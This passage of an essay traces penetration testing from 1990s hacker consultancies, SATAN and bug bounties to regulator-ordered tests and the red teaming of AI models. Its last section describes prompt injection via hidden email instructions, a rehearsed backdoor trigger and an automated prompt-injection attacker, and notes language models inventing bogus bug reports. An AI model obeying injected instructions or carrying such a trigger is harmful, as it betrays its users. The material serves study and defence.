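That laboratory housed half of IBM's "ethical hacking" team, which Charles Palmer had founded in 1995. A news story, *IBM hackers trying to help*, describes a group of about ten, split between New York and Zurich, with more than 100 client companies. The team broke into a client's networks with permission, watched how the company responded, and recommended repairs. eWEEK's *Big Blue Hacker for Hire* (2001) reported that IBM was selling break-ins for a fee and further services by subscription. Karger's later work there was mostly on building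 systems to withstand such attacks, including an operating system for smart cards.

Palmer's team would not hire "reformed" hackers, but many hackers found other ways into the trade. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman use archives and dozens of interviews to show how people from the computer underground became employable during the 1990s. One way was to publish the security flaws they found. Their abridged version, *From subversives to CEOs*, begins with Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993. Official advisories were often vague, and Bugtraq's users posted full details of flaws, sometimes with working attacks. Hackers argued there with system administrators and people writing from NASA and MITRE addresses, and some earned professional reputations that way.

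They also embarrassed vendors. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT. Microsoft replied that this was "not a security flaw" and that customers should protect their administrator accounts. Microsoft was partly right, since the tool worked only for someone who already had administrator access. But people reuse passwords, so an attacker who unscrambled them might get into other machines. That July, Microsoft staff had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's harshest critics. One thought the dinner was a good first effort. Another, Peiter Zatko of the Boston group L0pht, said he nearly walked out.

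L0pht's members joined a new consultancy, @stake, in 2000. Computerworld's *Hackers Are Your Friends* (2000) reported that @stake had about two dozen hackers on staff but that no big client would admit to hiring them. Attitudes changed, and an IBM profile describes a former L0pht member, Thomas, working for IBM's own team of paid attackers.

Goerzen and Coleman's interviewees had an obvious interest in saying that hackers made the industry take security seriously. Goerzen and Coleman also point to other causes, such as the dotcom boom, the Y2K problem and government funding after the September 2001 attacks. Their evidence is stronger on how hackers became credible than on how much of the demand for security hackers created.

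Consultants also had to keep their clients happy. In September 2003 @stake fired its chief technology officer, Dan Geer, who had just led a paper criticising Microsoft's dominance as a security risk. Microsoft was one of @stake's largest clients (;login:, 2003). Other consultants would have noticed the timing, though it proves nothing about any particular test report.

### SATAN and the automated scan

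Dan Farmer worked at the CERT Coordination Center, the emergency response team set up after a worm spread across the internet in 1988, and then at Sun Microsystems. In *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), he recalls getting permission to break into the workstations of Sun's chief executive and 50 vice presidents, and spending one winter holiday breaking into all but one vice president's. In 1993, he and the Dutch programmer Wietse Venema wrote a paper on how to break into computers and how to defend them, then spent two years automating the search for weaknesses.

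The result was SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. A user entered the name of a computer or network, and SATAN probed each machine to find out which services it was running. It then applied simple rules to the results and listed likely weaknesses, with advice on repairing them. CERT Coordination Center's *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), an advisory based on a pre-release version, lists 11 things the tool checked, including whether a machine shared its files with anyone who requested them. In exploratory mode, SATAN could also probe machines the user had not named, including other people's.

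Farmer and Venema released SATAN free on the internet on 5 April 1995. Press reports compared this to mailing automatic rifles to strangers. The Independent pointed out that every flaw SATAN looked for was already public. But the information had been hard to find and collect, and CERT thought that putting it in an easy-to-use tool increased the danger to sites that had not fixed the flaws. CERT also warned that somebody might extend SATAN to break into systems automatically.

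SATAN's defenders argued that administrators could now see what an attacker would see. Free scanners already existed, and CERT recommended two of them for use before the release. The Dutch response team CERT-NL (1995) had tested SATAN and was impressed. Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the plan to release SATAN. The Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* column reported that the company fired him, while he remembers being told to hand over the program, shelve it or leave.

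Farmer later remarked that the internet survived, which is true, but some sites may still have suffered. In the longer term, SATAN probably changed what customers thought they were buying. It could check a machine for known weaknesses, but it could not generate new hypotheses about an unfamiliar system, which takes up much of a tester's time in the flaw hypothesis methodology. A scan took much less labour, and a consultant could add a cover page to the output and call it a penetration test.

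### Tests that a rule requires

Purchasing rules made these services a routine expense. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required US agencies to test their security controls at least once a year, but it did not require penetration tests. FedRAMP, the later federal programme for approving cloud services, did require them, so a company that wanted to sell cloud computing to the government had to pay for one.

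The payment-card industry brought penetration testing to far more businesses. In December 2004, the big card companies issued a common security standard, which they enforced through the banks that handle merchants' payments. It required companies to scan their networks for known weaknesses every quarter and to have a separate penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change. A company's own staff could run the penetration test, and later versions of the standard required these testers to be qualified and independent of the people who ran the systems.

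Such rules helped, because many of these companies would otherwise have had no test. But buyers now wanted a report that would satisfy an assessor. They could save money by limiting the test to the systems that handled card numbers, which were all the rule covered, and by choosing a tester who would not look too closely. Ross Anderson had made the same complaint about laboratories that vendors pay to evaluate their products.

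Commercial tests were also much smaller than the government ones. Weissman's model test took four people six months, while a commercial test commonly lasts a week or two. In Network World's *Diary of a hack attack*, a reporter watched a consultant test a young internet mail company. The company could not afford a full attack or risk its servers going down, so the consultant did a "scouting expedition" of its outer defences instead. The limited test was a sensible purchase for a small company, but it did not show what an attacker willing to crash the servers could do.

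Valsmith and Chris (2010) argue that professional testers also think differently from criminals, and may be unaware of things a real attacker has to consider. Darmohray asked more than a dozen security professionals when they would recommend a penetration test, and concluded that the trade understood its uses and limits well. They saw a test as part of a wider security plan, not a substitute for one. A few clients checked the testers by planting security holes before the team arrived and counting how many it found, but the card standard had no such check.

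### Microsoft brings the attackers inside

A consultant who tests a finished product can only report its flaws. Microsoft tried to find flaws earlier in development. After several worms spread through its software in 2001, Bill Gates told staff in January 2002 that security was now the company's highest priority. Microsoft soon stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and looked for flaws in existing code.

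It then turned this one-off effort into a permanent procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle, and made it compulsory in 2004 for most products that faced the internet or handled sensitive data. Steven Lipner, by then at Microsoft, led much of this work, and he knew from the VAX project what high assurance could cost. The procedure had four main parts that came from adversarial testing or resembled it:

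1. In threat modelling, designers draw how data moves through the program and mark each place where it passes from something less trusted to something more trusted. At each one they ask how an attacker might, for example, pose as another user or alter the data.
2. In code review, programmers and automatic tools search the source code for known kinds of mistake. Microsoft also banned some standard functions that often led to them.
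3. In fuzzing, testers feed a program malformed input and watch for crashes. Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin had shown how well this worked in 1990, when random characters crashed or hung at least a quarter of the Unix utilities they tried. Microsoft required at least 100,000 malformed files for each file format that a product could read.
4. In the final security review, a central team checks before release whether the product group has done all this, looks again at flaws the group decided not to fix, and may attack the product or hire someone to do so. It can hold up the release.

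Threat modelling resembles the stage where a tiger team lists suspected flaws, but the designers do it while the design is still easy to change. Lipner and his colleague Michael Howard wrote in 2005 that a final review could not find every remaining flaw, and that its purpose was to judge whether the product was ready.

Microsoft also hired some of its old critics, a policy one L0pht member described to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". Window Snyder came from @stake and started BlueHat, a conference where outside hackers spoke to Microsoft's engineers.

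The company's own counts suggest that the lifecycle worked:

| Products compared | Period after release | Flaws disclosed before the lifecycle | Flaws disclosed after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows XP and Windows Vista | 1 year | 119 | 66 |
| SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005 | 3 years | 34 | 3 |

These are falls of 45% and 91%, but they're weak evidence for the size of the effect. Microsoft chose the comparisons. The number of disclosed flaws depends on how hard people look, and Vista was a less attractive target in its first year because it had few users. A count also gives minor and disastrous flaws equal weight. Vista had new protections that made some flaws harder to exploit, so even a perfect count could not separate the effects of testing and redesign. Still, the fall for SQL Server is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

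### Is it worth finding flaws one at a time?

The Anderson panel had called repeated patching a futile way to achieve multilevel security. The industry usually replies that its customers need a system that takes more effort to break into than it is worth to the attacker, not one that is impossible to break into, and that each round of testing increases the effort required.

Whether repairing flaws makes a system more secure depends largely on how many it has. Suppose that an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw in a month, and that testers have found and repaired half the flaws. If there were 10 to begin with, the repairs reduce the attacker's chance of finding at least one that month from 65% to 41%. If there were 1,000, the attacker is almost certain to find one either way. The panel was looking at systems with many flaws, where repairs hardly made an attack harder.

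In some later software, the supply of flaws seems to have run down over time. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied seven and a half years of flaws in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers searched their code for flaws and disclosed them openly. People reported flaws from the original version less often as time went on, as one would expect if fewer were left to find. But the process was slow. Half of these flaws had taken more than two and a half years to surface, and OpenBSD's developers were unusually careful.

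Testers also have to find the same flaws as the attackers. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 secret attack programs and the flaws they used. In a typical year, outsiders discovered only about 6% of the flaws in such a stockpile. This suggests that ordinary testing hinders a government with a private collection of flaws much less than it hinders a criminal using well-known methods.

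Karger and Schell raised a different objection in 2002. They argued that the industry kept finding individual examples of mistakes that it could have made nearly impossible. In a buffer overflow, a program copies too much data into a space in memory and overwrites whatever comes next, often letting an attacker run their own code. Buffer overflows were among the most common flaws of the time, but Multics had suffered almost none. Its main programming language, PL/I, required programmers to state the maximum length of a piece of text and automatically cut off anything longer, whereas C, the language of most later systems, left that to the programmer. Multics hardware also prevented data from being run as a program.

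This is a good argument against testing alone, but a weaker one against what Microsoft did. Banning a dangerous function removes a whole group of flaws, and in 2004 Microsoft added protection against running data as code to Windows XP. The record supports using tests to learn which kinds of mistake to prevent by design. A buyer who repairs only the items in an annual report gets less for the money, especially if the same programmers keep making the same mistakes.

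### AI agents and the price of a search

All these arguments depended on skilled testers being scarce and expensive, which AI agents have changed. In a competition that ended in August 2025, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, automated systems searched large open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, and also found 18 real flaws. As a rough comparison, Weissman's testers needed one or two person-weeks for each confirmed flaw, which would cost $2,400 to $4,800 at $60 an hour.

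AI agents can also attack live networks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 computers. The best agent came second overall. It reported nine valid flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct. One version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. The agent raised more false alarms than the people did and had trouble with programs that needed a mouse and screen. Models have improved a great deal since, so a buyer can probably now get better results for the same money.

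At these prices a company could test every new version of its software instead of one version a year, which would recover much of what the industry lost by making tests short and narrow. But somebody still has to confirm the reports, fix the flaws and get customers to install the fixes, and the cost of that work has not fallen as quickly as the cost of searching. Attackers can also run the same agents. The software maker's main advantage over them is that it can search the source code before release, when no customer has a copy to patch.

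## Bug bounties and attack tests ordered by regulators

A company that hires a penetration tester decides who attacks it, what they may attack and what happens to the report. Bug bounties and threat-led tests, which came later, give the company less control over these decisions. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report valid security flaws under published rules, so the company no longer picks its testers. A threat-led test is a red team exercise on a live organisation, modelled on intelligence about its likely attackers. A regulator usually orders the test and follows up on the repairs.

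### From Netscape to the large vendors

In September 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner found a way to break the encryption in Netscape Navigator, then the leading web browser, in 25 seconds. Within days, *Community ConneXion Offers Reward for Exposing Encryption Flaws* (sameer, 1995) announced that a small internet provider in Berkeley would reward people who exposed flaws in software advertised as secure.

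Netscape launched its own "Bugs Bounty" in October. *netscape rewards bug finders* (1995) describes a contest for users of the test version of Navigator 2.0, with prizes for the first person to report each bug. A serious security flaw was worth up to $1,000. Safari Books Online's *Implementation Flaws* traces the offer to front-page stories about flaws, which had shaken public confidence in the browser. A mailing-list thread that month was titled "Netscape rewards are an insult", but one reply, *Re* (1995), quotes Wagner calling the bounty an improvement because Netscape was beginning to accept outside review.

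Other vendors were slow to follow. In 2004, Mozilla offered $500 for each critical flaw, with money from outside donors (*Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities*). Google began paying in 2010, and by 2022 it had paid over $38 million for more than 13,000 reports, according to Security Affairs' *A new Google bug bounty program now covers Open Source projects*. That is about $2,900 per report. Microsoft did not start paying until 2013, but it later paid $16.6 million in one year, according to a SecurityWeek headline.

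### How a bounty works

A typical programme has seven steps:

1. The owner publishes a scope, which lists what people may test. Google, for example, sorts its open-source projects into tiers and pays more for flaws in the most sensitive ones.
2. The owner gives permission to test within that scope and sets limits, such as a ban on reading other users' data.
3. A finder sends a report that explains the flaw and how to reproduce it.
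4. In triage, the owner or a company such as HackerOne checks whether the flaw is real and new, and how serious it is.
5. The owner pays the first person to report it.
6. Programmers repair the flaw.
7. The owner publishes the details. For its Chrome browser, Google does this automatically 14 weeks after the repair.

The owner pays nothing for searches that fail. The finders take that risk, not the client as in the contracts Weissman preferred.

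### Disclosure and the law

Posting full details of a flaw on Bugtraq gave attackers the information before customers could protect themselves, but a vendor told privately could ignore the flaw. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and the details are published after the vendor has had time to fix it. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, helped make 90 days a common deadline.

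The arrangement needs both sides to cooperate. In June 1997 a Danish consultant who had found a flaw in Navigator withheld the details even from Netscape, whose staff had to find the flaw themselves (Kasichainula, *Re*, 1997).

People who found flaws also took a legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and the UK Computer Misuse Act of 1990 make it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, even with good intentions. Organisations could sue too. In August 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained an order that stopped three MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare cards at a hacker conference. A judge lifted the order after the conference ended.

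Many programmes now offer safe harbour, meaning that the owner authorises research within its rules and promises not to sue over it. The promise can't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems a tester touches. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This reduced the risk of federal prosecution, though a later administration could change the policy without changing the law.

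### Hack the Pentagon

In 2016 the US Defense Department, which had paid for some of the first tiger teams, borrowed the bounty from industry. Its trial, Hack the Pentagon, ran from April to May on five public websites and excluded all critical networks. Participants had to pass background checks, as Lemos (2016) reported in *Pentagon Bug Bounty Contest Uncovers at Least 100 Vulnerabilities*. The first report arrived 13 minutes after the start. The Department of Defense and press reports give these results:

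| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,410 |
| Participants who reported anything | more than 250 |
| Reports | 1,189 |
| Valid and unique flaws | 138 (12% of reports) |
| Total cost | $150,000 |
| Paid to participants | $71,200 |

U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* puts the bounty program's cost at less than $1,100 per flaw and cites the department's estimate that an outside firm would have charged $1 million for a similar audit. Nobody commissioned that audit, so its findings can't be compared with the bounty hunters'. A firm would also have had to examine everything in scope, whereas bounty hunters look wherever they expect to be paid. According to *Hack the Pentagon turns into $71,200 for white hat hackers*, one participant told a reporter that he had found only low-impact flaws of a kind that almost every website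 has.

The department repaired all 138 flaws within just over a month of the trial's end. Weapons programmes had a much worse record of fixing flaws, but a website is far easier to change than a weapon, and the Defense Secretary was personally promoting this trial.

Later rounds found more serious problems. Hack the Army, held at the end of 2016, produced 118 valid reports. In one, a participant combined two minor flaws to get from a public recruiting website to an internal network that should have required special credentials. Hack the Air Force added 207 valid reports in 2017. The department also adopted a standing policy in November 2016 that let anyone legally report flaws in its public websites, though without pay.

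### Who finds the flaws, and what they earn

The usual argument for bounties is that many independent people will notice things that one team would miss. Some of the best public figures on this come from curl, a free program for moving data over the internet that many other products include. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts describe a programme that began in April 2019 and received 477 reports in its first five and a half years. Of these, 73 described real security flaws, 92 described ordinary bugs and 311 described neither.

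The curl project paid 27 people for 69 flaws, but Harry Sintonen alone found 25, and the top five found 44. A few skilled people therefore provided most of the benefit, though curl might never have known to hire them without an open offer.

Even the best researchers earned little. Sintonen made $29,620, or about $5,400 a year. Rewards in Hack the Pentagon averaged about $50 per participant. Someone can also work for weeks and get nothing because another person reported the same flaw first. The money may also run out. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* announced the end of rewards for another widely used free program.

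These terms discourage long work on a system's design. A tester paid per flaw earns more by trying a familiar trick on many websites than by spending six months on one architecture. In 1995 a critic complained that Netscape should be rethinking its design process, and asked whether its browser could pass an Orange Book evaluation. Only 3 of the 73 curl flaws were high-severity and none was critical, which fits this worry. But curl's developers had tested it heavily, so there may have been few serious flaws to find. Stenberg also says that the best finders study the protocols, architecture and code together and look for inconsistencies, much as a tiger team did.

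### AI-generated reports

In 2025 the share of security reports sent to curl that described real flaws fell from more than 15% to less than 5%. Many of the reports were plausible text that a language model had made up. Each report took three or four members of the security team half an hour or more. Even with three people spending half an hour each, the team was working at least 30 hours for each real flaw, up from about 10. Some members had only three hours a week for curl. The project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026.

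The reports then got much better. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that people had used AI to some extent in all of the hundreds of reports that arrived in recent months. He credits better tools, and maintainers of other projects saw the same change. But by May, reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, as Willison (2026) noted in *The pressure*.

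A bug report can be accurate without describing a security flaw. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities from its scanning service. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected 4. One of the rejected reports recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described.

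This may partly explain why Google's experience sounds so different. According to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, Google's open-source bounty stopped accepting reports of product flaws on 1 October 2026 because automated submissions were increasing and the vast majority of them were not valid. A programme that counts only security flaws as valid would have rejected 89% of Anthropic's findings on curl, although 91% of them described something that needed fixing. Google also still offered money, which gives people a reason to send weak reports. Payment can't be the whole explanation, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties in 2025 and saw no comparable rise.

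Finding flaws is now often easier than repairing them. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards, had spent 80% of its payouts on discoveries and 20% on repairs. It stopped taking new reports in 2026 because that split no longer made sense, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. A rich vendor can expand its repair work in a way that a small project can't easily match. Microsoft, for example, fixed 79 flaws in March 2026 and 966 in September, according to TechRadar. AI can also write repairs, but researchers at 1Password found that about half of the AI-written patches they tested left at least one way to exploit the flaw.

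AI has also weakened the case for keeping flaws secret while they are being fixed. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network program HAProxy, says in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that secrecy is pointless if anyone with a common tool can find the same flaw the next day. RAND found in 2017, before these AI tools existed, that outsiders seldom rediscover secret flaws. Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled its less serious flaws in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, but hopes more people will help with the work.

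### The Bank of England's CBEST scheme

A bounty can't show whether a bank would notice an intruder, because it covers only the systems that the bank chooses to list. British financial regulators have tested this since 2014 through CBEST, a scheme for banks, insurers and the companies that run payment and trading systems. Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* sets out the roles, which resemble those in military red team exercises. A test goes through six steps:

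1. The regulator writes to the firm, which has 40 working days to get in touch. A firm can also ask for a test, and the regulator may request one after an incident.
2. The firm forms a control group of a few senior people, who manage the test under a code name. No other staff may know about it, and the regulator must approve any change in membership.
3. The regulator identifies the services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system. The control group lists the systems behind them, and the two sides agree what the attackers should try to do.
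4. An outside intelligence company spends about 10 weeks working out who might attack the firm and what they could learn about it. It then writes attack scenarios.
5. A separate company carries out these scenarios on the firm's live systems, in a phase of about 14 weeks. The control group can halt the attack if it threatens real damage.
6. The testers report the flaws and assess how well the staff detected and handled the attack. The firm writes a repair plan, and the regulator supervises the work.

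The average test takes 9 to 12 months. Testers must have permission for every system in scope, because testing without it could breach the Computer Misuse Act.

The firm chooses and pays both companies, so CBEST has the conflict of interest that Ross Anderson saw in product evaluation. To limit this, the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires both companies to be accredited and to tell the regulator if the firm leaves weak systems out of scope, warns its defenders about the test or presses for a more favourable report. A company that reports its client will probably lose the client, so this duty may have little effect. The regulator's right to see every draft of the reports looks like a stronger safeguard.

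### From TIBER-EU to a legal duty

The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. It gave national authorities a common method, so that a bank working in several countries could have one test that all the authorities accepted. Each authority decided whether to adopt the framework.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, turned threat-led penetration testing into a legal duty, at least every three years, for the financial firms that authorities select. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) set detailed rules, which took effect that July and use a method drawn from TIBER-EU. Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025) describes them as the first harmonised standards for these tests across the EU's financial sector.

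The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, and the attackers have four more weeks to report. DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full* also gives a 10-week limit for the defenders' report and a joint replay, in which both sides go through the attack together so that the defenders can see the alarms they missed. Some firms may use their own staff as attackers, but they must bring in outsiders for every third test. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190* estimates a typical budget at €150,000 to €500,000, and the low end of that range is about what the whole of Hack the Pentagon cost.

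### The same weaknesses every year

The Bank publishes combined findings without naming firms. Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic:

- Firms had not installed security updates or had set up systems inconsistently.
- Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and on shared drives.
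- Accounts had more access than their users needed, and networks had too few internal barriers.
- Monitoring missed the early stages of attacks and the removal of data.
- Help desks did not properly check who was calling.

The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) lists much the same problems. It adds that some firms lacked a second login check on critical systems, and that some detected the attackers but failed to contain them. The Bank's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) said that its findings "again" pointed to basic security practices.

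The tests may still be improving security. Different firms take part each year, so one bank may have fixed its flaws before another is found to have the same ones. A large bank also has so many accounts and machines that a skilled team with 14 weeks will probably find a weak password somewhere. The Bank could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how often each weakness appeared and how firms' second tests compared with their first. It warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying cause in place, and it wants firms to check that a repair has reduced the risk.

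### Open offers and compulsory tests compared

| | Bug bounty | Threat-led test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Anyone who meets the rules may test the listed products, usually from outside | One accredited team attacks live systems and may play an insider |
| Incentive | Money for each new, valid flaw | A fee from the firm, whatever the team finds |
| Secrecy | The offer is public, and details often follow after repair | Few staff know, and only combined findings come out |
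| Power to compel repair | Publication, if the rules allow it | A regulator supervises the repair plan |

A bounty hunter who finds a flaw in a popular browser can embarrass the vendor by publishing it. This threat is much weaker if the programme pays only hunters who stay silent, or if few people have heard of the product. A financial regulator has legal powers over the firms it regulates, so it doesn't need to rely on embarrassment.

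But regulators use those powers on only a few organisations at a time. The 13 British tests in 2025 covered a small part of the financial sector, and each took most of a year. In 2024 the British regulators introduced a companion scheme, STAR-FS, for a wider range of firms, but so far they have encouraged rather than required firms to use it.

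## How red teaming was adapted to AI models

In 2018, Microsoft set up a team to attack its own AI systems. The team grew out of the company's existing red teams, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). At first it looked for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories, such as genuine and fraudulent web pages. This was close to what red teams already did, because getting a fraudulent page past a filter defeats a security control.

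Red teaming changed when companies began building chatbots on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. A chatbot can do harm without anyone breaking into a system. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew an earlier chatbot, Tay, after users, just by talking to it, got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers.

### The first language model studies

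In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave Tay as an example of what testers should catch before release. Working mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, they used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to check whether each answer was offensive.

Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive answers, a rate of 3.7%. Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writing model by rewarding it whenever the chatbot gave an offensive answer, and the rate rose above 40%. But 78% of the new questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what someone would do if they were invisible often drew an offensive answer. Most of the extra failures therefore came from the same weakness. The classifier could also miss offensive answers. The researchers presented the method as an addition to testing by people.

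For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to get harmful answers out of models of three sizes and four types. After each turn, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers chose not to define "harmful". At the end, the worker rated their own attack's success from 0 to 4, whereas a tiger team had proved its success by taking control of a machine.

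The workers made 38,961 attacks, and roughly 50 people made about 80% of them. Models became harder to attack as they got larger if developers had trained them on human judgements of good and bad answers, but not if they were plain models or had only received examples of good behaviour. The hardest system to attack generated 16 answers and kept the least harmful, but it often avoided harm by being evasive. Testers who count only harmful answers will not detect this unhelpfulness.

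OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release. The experts tested early versions, then later ones that had some safeguards. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes their work as useful but not a comprehensive evaluation of the risks. It borrows a definition of red teaming that covers flaws in plans and organisations as well as technical systems, although these experts were testing a model.

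Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on GPT-4. The company said in 2023 that its staff first attacked the model itself and then the whole search product. Dozens of experts spent hundreds of hours testing the product. Testing the model early helps its developers improve it, but only testing the product can show whether the filters and search functions around the model cause or prevent failures.

### DEF CON and the executive order

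In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON held a public contest to attack eight language models from several companies. The White House science office helped design it. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 2,244 participants, who held 17,469 conversations averaging about nine messages each. KQED described a game board that offered 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people.

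Mislove (2023), writing for the science office in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, said the event had shown that outside red teaming could work for AI at scale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was less sure that the event counted as red teaming. Participants attacked the models almost entirely by typing requests, which CSET thought was closer to stress testing than to hacking. The event also left out attacks that security staff worry about, such as stealing the model. Google's red team, for example, rehearsed planting a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when it receives a particular word. Such a trigger is much like the trap door that Karger and Schell put into Multics.

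That October, President Biden's executive order on AI gave AI red teaming an official definition. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) summarises it as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out that this is broader than the usual security definition, since the testers don't have to imitate an attacker. The definition mattered because the order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their red team results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but people still use the term this broadly.

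### An operation at Microsoft

By October 2024 Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each attack by the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the weakness that lets the attack work and the impact if it succeeds. For example, a scammer (the actor) could attack an AI assistant that summarises emails (the system) by sending its user an email with hidden instructions to show the user a malicious link. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, works because language models have trouble telling their user's instructions from text they are only supposed to read (the weakness), and it might lead to stolen data (the impact).

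An operation goes roughly as follows:

1. The testers choose which harms to look for, based on what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model is more dangerous summarising patients' records than helping someone write stories.
2. They decide whom to imitate. This may be a criminal or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.
3. They attempt the attack, usually starting with simple methods. A free Microsoft tool called PyRIT can generate variations on a request and send them automatically.
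4. They score the answers. Software can recognise hate speech fairly well, but the team calls in specialists to judge answers about medicine or weapons.
5. A separate team measures how serious the problem is, as Microsoft explains in an article on the process, and other staff work on reducing it.
6. The testers attack again. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair.

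Testers using the flaw hypothesis methodology started from a system's documents and considered what might be wrong with it. Microsoft's testers instead start from a possible harm and work backwards to the ways someone could cause it. This approach suits a system whose behavior is hard to predict from its documents.

In one operation the team tested an image generator for gender bias, taking the role of an average user with no bad intentions. The testers asked for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving a gender, generated 50 images for each request, and labelled the people by hand. Fifty images are enough to reveal a strong stereotype but not a slight one. If half of the secretaries in a sample are women, the generator's true rate could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower.

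The testers then had to decide what counted as a failure. One person might want the images to match the actual share of women among secretaries, while another might want an even split. The developers could retrain the model or add instructions to users' requests. The testers would then have to generate new images to check whether the balance had improved and whether anything else had got worse.

In another operation, the team found a conventional security flaw that needed much less interpretation. An AI video service relied on an outdated component, which let an attacker use a specially made file to reach the company's internal resources. The developers made a standard repair by updating the component and isolating it from the network.

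Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from the operations:

1. Work out what the system can do and where people will use it.
2. Simple attacks often work as well as ones that require mathematical analysis of the model.
3. Red teaming can find new kinds of harm, whereas a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) measures known ones.
4. Automation helps testers cover more risks.
5. People still have to supply judgement, expertise and knowledge of other cultures.
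6. Harms such as bias are common but hard to measure.
7. Language models make old security risks worse and add new ones.
8. The work of securing AI systems will never be finished.

They still consider the work worthwhile despite the last lesson. Like the software industry, they want to make attacks cost more than attackers can gain. They hope that prompt injection will become like the buffer overflow, which still exists but is much less of a problem than it was. This comparison may be too hopeful, because hardware can block data from running as code, while a language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text.

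### Automated attackers

Laboratories now use far stronger versions of the DeepMind method. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. OpenAI rewarded the attacker when an attack worked and the defending models when they resisted and finished their original task, so each side had to improve as the other did. The training used about as much computing power as the equivalent stage of training for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

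Early versions of the attacker, like DeepMind's question writer, often settled on a narrow set of tricks. This happened when the attacker practised against a single defender, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. The finished attacker found successful attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It also succeeded more often than the human contestants on scenarios from a 2025 contest. Wallace and colleagues write that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses.

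OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red then succeeded against the new model less than 4% of the time, but a different attacker might do better because GPT-5.6 had learned from this one. OpenAI also kept some of the strongest attacks and whole types of task out of the training. On these harder tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, although scoring errors account for some of the failures. A single success rate therefore means little without knowing which attacker was used and what the model was trained on.

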